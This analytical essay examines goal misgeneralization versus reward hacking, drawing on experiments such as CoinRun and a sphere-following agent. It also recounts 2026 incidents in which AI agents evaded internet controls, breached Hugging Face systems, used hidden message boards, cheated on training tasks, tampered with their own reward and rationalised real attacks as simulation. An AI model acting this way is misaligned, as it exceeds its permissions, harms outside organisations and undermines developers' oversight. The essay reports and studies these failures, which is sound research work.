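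Developers can also use AI to improve the evaluator. In debate, for example, two AI players earn reward by convincingly pointing out flaws in each other's actions, and a model that shares weights with the one being evaluated may reveal what the evaluated model knows. This should let people judge more cases. But Theorem 5.2 implies that some risk remains as long as the improved evaluator would still be wrong in some cases and the training strategy is still indifferent.

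### Limits of principle, cost and knowledge

The scheduling assistant fails because developers have limited knowledge and resources. A developer who thinks of a pandemic can simulate one, and Amin and Singh's observer, who can arrange environments freely, could remove all the ambiguity that matters. No developer can list every fixed feature, so some ambiguity will always remain, but a developer could in principle vary any particular feature. Tree Gridworld is similar, except that a mistake there may be impossible to undo.

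Any given evaluator is limited in principle to questions they can judge, because correct feedback on other questions does not exist until someone can work out the answers. A developer can move this limit by spending more on better evaluators. The limit is stricter for a deceptive model that can recognize training, because no additional behavioural feedback would distinguish it from the intended system. Whether methods that look inside the network can distinguish them is an open technical question.

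A defender of the strong form could reply that developers who can't rule out a wrong goal should not release the system. That may be good advice, but the system would have acquired its goal before release. If the defender says instead that nobody should train such a system, the supposed fault is the decision to attempt the work, however well the developer organized it.

Still, these arguments show only that a careful developer could end up with a system that has a wrong goal. The strong form is a claim about actual cases, so refuting it this way would require a real system that learned to simulate its evaluator even though its feedback was correct and its developers did every step well.

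## Do experiments designed to fail tell us about real developers?

Researchers caused most of these failures on purpose. In the first maze experiment, Langosco's group put the cheese in the corner to see whether the agent would learn to prefer the corner, and nobody was trying to prevent that. A sceptic can therefore say that such experiments show little about real developers, just as a crash test shows little about how often people crash.

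Shah and colleagues concede that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how likely it is in practice. The group later recalled that Monster Gridworld took a good deal of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. For example, they thought that a language model that summarized news might learn to value stating facts, and would then invent some when it summarized essays. It did sometimes invent facts, but mostly it behaved oddly. Anyone who counts only the published failures will overestimate how easily they occur.

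A single real exception, however rare, would refute the strong form of the organizational account, but an experiment designed to fail can't provide one, because the researcher left out a precaution on purpose. Such experiments are more useful for testing the weak form, since they show that changing the training levels changes the goal. They don't show how much an ordinary developer would gain from such a change, which depends on how often ordinary training has similar omissions.

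The objection only partly applies to CoinRun, where Langosco's group arranged the test but not the training. They used the standard training levels, which other people had built for another purpose. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* had learned the wrong goal on such levels before anyone moved the coin to test for it.

Shah and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how common goal misgeneralization is. Researchers would list features that stay fixed in training, vary them in testing, and measure what fraction lead to a wrong goal. The result would depend on the list, since adding ten trivial background features would lower the fraction without making any agent safer. It would still be a much better guide to how common the problem is than a collection of striking examples.

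### An agent that followed a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found two of their examples in systems that people had built for other reasons. One is InstructGPT, though its feedback may not have been correct. The other is the agent that visits coloured spheres, which another DeepMind team described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). That team wanted an agent that could learn from a demonstration on the spot, as people do when they copy a recipe from television.

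Each game takes place in a hilly world with obstacles and at least four spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a hidden circular order, in either direction. The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, the agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each incorrect one. With five spheres, there are 24 possible circular orders and two are correct, so a random guess succeeds one time in 12.

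During training, a scripted expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, then dropped out partway through. The agent's network had a memory, so it could continue alone. The agent earned reward only for its own visits, never for staying near the bot. The designers also trained the network to predict where the bot was, because without a bias of this kind the agent might not have learned to use the demonstration.

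The agent learned to follow the bot very faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit it completed went in the direction the bot had shown. It followed just as faithfully when the bot was wrong. If the bot switched to an incorrect order halfway through an episode, the agent kept following. If the bot showed an incorrect order and then left, the agent repeated that order by itself.

In Shah and colleagues' test, the partner that went in the wrong order never dropped out, so the agent kept following it and losing points, although it could observe the losses. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. This failure of skill lowered its score much less than following the partner did.

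The bot had always been right in training, so an agent that followed it had no reason to learn what a run of penalties meant. Ideally, the agent would have noticed the first penalty, abandoned the bot and found the order by trial and error. But Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it could not solve the task when the bot was absent for the whole episode, so it may never have learned to explore on its own. The failure may therefore reflect a missing skill rather than a wrong goal. Still, the agent could have stopped following the bot, which would have scored better.

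The team did not design this training to fail, and they worked hard to make it varied. An automatic procedure adjusted the range of training tasks as the agent improved. The agent could even learn a route from a bot whose movements were up to 30% noise, though it had met no such bot in training. But the team did not vary whether the bot was right. They call the agent's behaviour "unsurprising", since it had met only near-perfect experts, and propose training it with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives. They hypothesise that it might then learn which partners to copy and when to explore alone, but they did not test this.

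This is a real failure under a correct reward, but it is a poor counterexample to the strong form. The team found the failure unsurprising, so they can hardly say that no competent search would have revealed it. Their own tests with bad demonstrations did reveal it, and they listed the result among the agent's limitations. It would be harsh to call them negligent for leaving unreliable partners out of training, because they had no product to release and such partners might have kept the agent from learning to follow at all. A company that wanted to sell the agent would have had to try training it with unreliable partners first.

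### Language models

For their language-model example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, examples in a prompt and did not train it further. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. It failed only when there were no unknowns, asking "What's 6?" as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

The group started with the idea that a model might learn to gather information for its own sake, then wrote a task to show it, so the Gopher example is one of the arranged ones. It is probably also the easiest to fix, since one worked example without unknowns might be enough. It still shows that this kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning.

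Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used prompting in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

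This looks like Keys and Chests, but the evidence for a wrong goal is weaker. With the door gone, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and about 97% of its moves were optimal. The 75% is therefore based on a small number of moves, and some of those would have led towards the key by chance. Others may have been mistakes about the map. In grids without keys, Arghal and colleagues used the network's internal activity to estimate where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if it and the goal had actually been in those positions.

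Nobody trained the model on this task, either. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override this association. That is plausible, but they did not examine the model's training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the feedback during training was correct.

A language-model counterpart to CoinRun would need feedback that someone had checked throughout training, and a wrong goal that appeared only after training. Neither Gopher nor GPT-OSS-20B provides that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) illustrates badly specified goals with AI systems that answer questions, but it still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the agent that ignored the moved coin. Perhaps the report uses that example because it is easy to explain. Clean cases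 are also harder to establish in language models, because someone has to know what feedback the model received over long and varied training.

Developers train these models in several stages, for instance on text, then on human judgments, then on tasks with checkable answers. Brown and Young studied a small version of this with their maze agents, training a planned set of combinations instead of looking for failures. When the goal objects in two stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent came to value the new object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross and then a red ring might value red more and learn little about rings. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. If large models behave similarly, a developer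 who checks only the feedback from the last stage could miss why a model prefers what it does. But these were small networks that saw pictures of mazes, so the comparison is loose.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had staff working to prevent models from cheating in training, so the complaint that nobody was trying to prevent the failure does not apply to these cases, although they do not show that the reward was correct.

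OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that included impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goal. That phrase would also fit what Perrow calls a normal accident.

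The impossible tasks resulted from a fault in how people had set up the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board.

But the confluence does not explain why the models were inclined to cheat. OpenAI searched its records of past training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. The reward was therefore wrong in at least some training tasks, which makes this reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming, rather than goal misgeneralization.

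An organizational account explains much of this easily. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This fits what Turner called an incubation period, in which warning signs build up before a disaster.

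The setting also affected how often the disposition appeared. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but it does not show that the disposition was gone, since a CoinRun agent that has learned the wrong goal also looks harmless on levels with the coin at the end.

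Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) more explicitly separates faults in configuration from faults in the models. In the three incidents it disclosed in July, an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Someone had mistakenly left it connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic also identifies two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

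In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model still took unauthorized actions, which an accidental connection cannot explain.

A letter from the office of US Representative Casar quotes Anthropic's account of one of the July incidents. Mythos 5 correctly worked out that an action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. That sounds more like a convenient false belief than a wrong goal. Anthropic says it has not fully answered to what extent the models had determined that the internet was real, or whether they knowingly disregarded the signs.

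Anthropic suspects that these dispositions come from its training tasks. It has found that tasks a model can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken setups. It also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

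Anthropic tested its suspicion by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model attacked outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

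This too was an experiment designed to fail. It shows that concentrated bad feedback can produce such behaviour, but not that the smaller amount in ordinary training caused the July incidents. Anthropic claims only that the incidents were probably related in part to that feedback. It also suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, which may be true, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it.

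One smaller episode looks more like goal misgeneralization. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company describes this as an unwanted generalization from tasks that did mention one. The behaviour resembles Gopher's question about the value of 6. If the notes were appropriate on the original tasks, the feedback there may have been correct. But Anthropic treats the notes as a sign of reward hacking, and the same model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks. This modestly supports the weak form, because people noticed an unwanted habit and acted on it, but it doesn't show whether the feedback had been right.

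Anthropic's tests before release were less successful, and it reported in a later assessment that they had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Like the test with the moved coin, this exercise is easy to describe once someone has seen the failure.

### What records would show whether the reward was correct?

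The reward in CoinRun was correct, but nobody was trying to prevent the failure, at least in the 2021 experiments. In the 2026 incidents, people were trying to prevent failures, but some rewards were wrong and the companies admit to several lapses. Watching the models more closely would not show whether a wrong reward caused the behaviour, because a model that cheats looks the same whether its training rewarded cheating or merely never penalized it.

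Outside investigators have so far seen little of the relevant evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Almost all the data they analysed came from July 7 to 13. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded the earlier message boards in training, which bear most on how the agents learned to behave this way.

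A fuller inquiry would need several kinds of record:

| What someone would need to know | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether training rewarded the unwanted behaviour | Complete attempts at similar training tasks, with the reward for each |
| What the intended behaviour would have earned | The grading rules, applied to an honest attempt that ends in failure |
| Whether any task separated the two | Every version of the training tasks, and how often the model met each |
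| When the disposition appeared | Copies of the model saved at different points in training |
| What the test setting contributed | The exact instructions, permissions and network settings |
| What the developer knew | Dated warnings, and the reasons people gave for dismissing them |

The second row is easy to overlook. Suppose a training task is impossible and the grader rewards only solutions, so an agent that honestly reports failure gets zero. If another agent cheats undetected and gets 1, the reward is plainly wrong. If the grader instead catches every cheat and gives it zero, it makes no mistake about who solved the task, but it scores cheating and honesty the same. The designers surely did not intend that, so this reward also fails the definition of a correct reward. A developer would have to remove the impossible tasks or reward honest reports of failure before claiming that its feedback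 was correct.

With these records, a developer could take a saved copy of the model from before the disposition appeared, remove the faulty tasks and repeat the rest of the training. This would be a much better test than any inspection of the incident. If the disposition did not return, the faulty tasks were probably the cause. If it returned under feedback that reviewers had checked, it would be a good candidate for goal misgeneralization in a real system. Anthropic's return to an earlier copy in February suggests that developers keep the copies they would need. Repeating a long training run is expensive, though a first test might use a smaller model.

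Even then, "checked" would be a matter of degree. OpenAI found new kinds of cheating only when it reviewed millions of past attempts with better methods and a clearer idea of what to look for, and a later review might find more. The CoinRun reward, by contrast, is a single rule that anyone can read in full, so researchers who want to be sure the reward was correct still have good reason to study small games.
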